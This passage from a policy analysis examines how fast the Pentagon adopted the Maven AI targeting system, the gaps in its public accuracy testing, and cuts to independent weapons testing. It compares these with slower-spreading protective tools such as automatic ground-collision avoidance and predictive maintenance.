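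By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that the number has since reached about 80,000, based on Palantir's statement that it doubles every six months. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

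Militaries have adopted AI targeting quickly partly because staff can count its output. CSIS reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and Kane and Chaudhry put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The true saving could be much smaller, because this compares an exercise with a real war, but even a tenth of it would strengthen the case for funding.

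These numbers measure how much work was done, not whether it was worth doing. Steckler notes that the bombing of Iran did not readily produce favorable strategic results, and he compares strike counts with the count of bombs dropped in Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of success. Still, a commander who has to report progress every morning will find a strike count much easier to use than an estimate of how the strikes affected the enemy.

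Commanders and their staffs also wanted the system. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Emelia Probasco, one of the CSET researchers, as saying that Maven is growing "because people like it". Staff had previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. Maven removed this drudgery for the same headquarters that had put up with it, whereas a hospital's sepsis alarm often burdens one department and benefits another.

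Finally, Maven sped up an existing routine. Military staffs already gathered intelligence, compared options and brought them to a commander for approval. Maven put these steps on one screen without changing the commander's authority. In Horowitz's terms, it required little organizational capital, at least at first. It also avoided much of the Pentagon's process. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes Probasco as saying that Maven became successful "because it has very little structure", and that it would probably have grown more slowly as a program of record.

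Probasco connects the lack of structure with the absence of formal training and a shortage of computing power. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for future Maven trainers in February 2026, and the official in charge of its training plan said the system was "being fielded so fast" that training had to catch up. In August, sources told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department had disclosed very little to show that Maven had moved beyond fragmented deployments. A command can have licenses and many users without having changed how it works.

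### An accuracy figure from 2024

The latest public test of Maven's accuracy also comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Kane and Chaudhry, as of 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

This doesn't mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong thing. People review what the software detects, and most detections never lead to a strike. The software has also had two years to improve, and CSIS writes that "by all accounts" its performance has improved dramatically, but no published data show by how much. Kane and Chaudhry say that even people inside the program can't tell how many identifications were correct during the Iran campaign. Outsiders can't check this claim, because the Pentagon may have classified results.

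Maven identifies objects all day long, so a lack of events doesn't excuse the missing accuracy figure. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can't learn much by counting midair collisions because they are so rare. Testers would need about 1,000 independent examples of known identity to measure a 60% accuracy rate to within three percentage points. Confirming what each object was takes work, especially in a war zone. An enemy could exploit a published list of weaknesses, but the Pentagon could still give the results to Congress and to outside experts with security clearances.

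Accuracy matters more as reviewers get less time. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If a cell of 20 people split these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine reported that officers put the system's error rate at 10% and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting.

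An American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. Steckler puts the death toll at more than 175 children and teachers, while Kane and Chaudhry give 156 people, including 120 children. Steckler notes that the strike is under formal investigation. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to failures in the wider targeting system, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete AI error. If they are right, testing image recognition alone would not have revealed the problem. Testers would need to examine the whole process, including the age of its data and what reviewers actually check.

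The main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't cover decision-support systems, according to *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Fewer testers, more models

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half the 94 staff it had before, according to Military Times (2025). Steckler, however, puts the cut at nearly 74%, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions nearly 100 civilian posts, more than Military Times's count of the whole staff.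 The figures evidently don't all cover the same people.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the test office | 94 | 46 |
| Programs on its oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| AI companies approved for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks | 1 | 8 |
| Maven users | 20,000 | About 80,000 (estimate) |

The figures for the oversight list come from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The list also leaves out most of the fastest-moving programs. In February 2026 it included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a streamlined path for fielding new equipment (Military Times, 2026), although the office that keeps the list had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of that path.

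*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, including programs they lacked the expertise to oversee.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has asked for new AI models much sooner. Its January 2026 strategy calls for fielding leading models within 30 days of release, and a presidential memorandum in June repeated the target. If each of the eight approved companies released a major model every three months, the Pentagon would have to evaluate 32 models a year, with two or three under evaluation at any time, and each new one might fail in ways the last one didn't.

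The test office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, so it couldn't test them well even with its old staff. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began developing clearer testing processes in spring 2026, but then lost staff to a resignation program and a return-to-office order. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by August the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon hadn't set up any of them.

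Feinberg's memo promised that Maven's new status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running the program. An anonymous source said the director appointed in the summer had already left the post.

### Does testing slow adoption or speed it up?

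The Pentagon regards many of its old checks as dangerous in themselves. Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and nonessential functions that affected the ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected the cuts to the office to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

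In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues more broadly that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action." Getting from a call for proposals to permission to run software on a military network can take 18 months. He has a point, since soldiers may be relying on a worse system in the meantime, and much of the paperwork doesn't test whether the new one works. Kane and Chaudhry agree that removing many of these barriers was overdue.

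They disagree about what should come next. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but he and Kane argue partly that a larger testing capacity would get more AI into use faster. Commanders field systems they trust, and a test they respect gives them a reason to trust a system. If a new model arrives after 30 days and nobody knows how it fails, operators may work around it.

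The warship's captain is an example of what they mean. GAO also found in December 2025 that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon could speed up its purchases by testing this way more often. But that finding is about well-designed testing, and a slow test at the end of development could still add years.

Maven doesn't fit this argument well, because it spread without any recent public accuracy figures. Its users came to trust it by using it, and they learned how much time it saves but, as with the first Epic sepsis model, little about what it misses. So testing may do little to speed up adoption of tools whose benefits users see on the first day. It should matter more for a tool such as a ship's defensive software, which crews can't safely judge by trying it in battle. For Maven, a test would mainly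 help show where users' trust is misplaced.

Kane and Chaudhry propose that university-based and federally funded research centers use classified data to repeat the comparison with human analysts for each new model version. The centers would also measure how closely operators check the output at wartime speed. This second test is especially useful because even an accurate model can lead to bad decisions if people stop checking its output.

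### CSET's findings on decision support

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more optimistic about these systems. They think AI could bring improvements as large as Maven's to other staff work, including supplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling aircraft, which now takes 72 hours of planning. The scheduling problem resembles one that parcel companies solve every day, so suitable software largely exists.

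Their ammunition example also shows how a gain at one step can create a shortage at the next, since units that fire faster run out of ammunition sooner unless their resupply speeds up too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the military also adapts decision roles, validation and human oversight. English hospitals had the same problem when they got X-ray reports sooner but had no CT scanner free.

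They also list ways decision support can go wrong. Officers may stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has done it. Leaders who see a faster process may allow too few people and too little time for the judgments people still have to make. The models can fail without warning and can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Good interfaces, operator certification and continuous testing would reduce these risks, but the military still lacks tools to detect many of the failures automatically.

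The main obstacle they found was access to data about the military's own forces. Over two decades, the services have made significant progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but relatively little in sharing which aircraft can fly, which pilots are qualified for which weapons, and where the repair parts are. Units often keep this information in their own spreadsheets and understandably worry that others will misread it or find mistakes in it. But planners can't take a pilot's qualifications into account if only the pilot's squadron knows about them.

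### Tools that protect the force's own people

Some tools that protect service members have taken much longer to reach them than Maven took to reach headquarters. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares a fighter's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It follows fixed rules instead of using machine learning, but it monitors for danger as a machine-learning tool would.

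The danger of flying a working aircraft into the ground was well known. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes accounted for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. The Air Force flew early versions of an automatic system to prevent them in the 1980s, and American and Swedish engineers tested a more mature version in 1998. In 2010, NASA and the Air Force completed flight tests of the version meant for service. F-16 squadrons began receiving it in 2014, 16 years after the 1998 tests.

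By early 2019, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived toward the desert until the software pulled it out. The evidence for these rescues is unusually good because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading and whether the pilot or the software recovered it.

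Eight pilots in about four and a half years is 1.8 a year. At that rate, the four years between the final tests and fielding led to about seven deaths. This is a rough estimate, since chance plays a large part in such small numbers and no air force can equip every aircraft at once.

Some of the earlier delay protected pilots. A system that pulls up when it shouldn't could cause a collision with another aircraft in formation, and pilots would switch it off. So the engineers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing the crash third. Meeting all three goals took years of flying, accurate terrain maps and digital flight controls that older F-16s lacked. But for much of the time between 1998 and the later tests, there was no funded plan to put the system into service. It gained support after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the services in 2003 to halve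 their accident rates.

Horowitz's theory doesn't explain this case very well, because the system was cheap compared with a fighter and pilots could go on flying much as before. But no commander needed it for daily work. The pilots it would save can't ask for it because they don't know they will need it, and squadrons have nothing to report when a crash doesn't happen.

Predictive maintenance has had a similar problem for even longer. It uses sensor readings and past repairs to forecast when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it first. The Defense Department told the services to adopt it in 2002, but GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that they had made limited progress and weren't consistently measuring the results. The Army did use Black Hawk flight data for maintenance, but not to check how high its crews were flying.

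Suppose software tells a helicopter unit to replace ten parts, three of which would otherwise fail within a month. If the unit replaces all ten, it grounds aircraft it needs today and throws away seven good parts, and nobody sees the three failures it prevented, one of which might have happened in flight. If it waits, it meets this week's flying target but may fall into a capability trap, in which next month's emergency repairs crowd out early replacements.

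Tools seem to spread fastest when a commander feels the need for them every day. The Army adopted Patriot's automatic mode quickly when Iraqi missiles threatened its own troops, but its armed helicopters never worked well with their drones, so these examples don't prove that militaries always favor attack over protection. Daily need could eventually help maintenance tools spread too. Stanley said the war with Iran showed the need to plan operations against a 90-day forecast of munitions, and the Pentagon is now adding supply and readiness data to Maven. A commander who can see on the same screen how many helicopters will be out of action next month has a reason to ask for the repair data.
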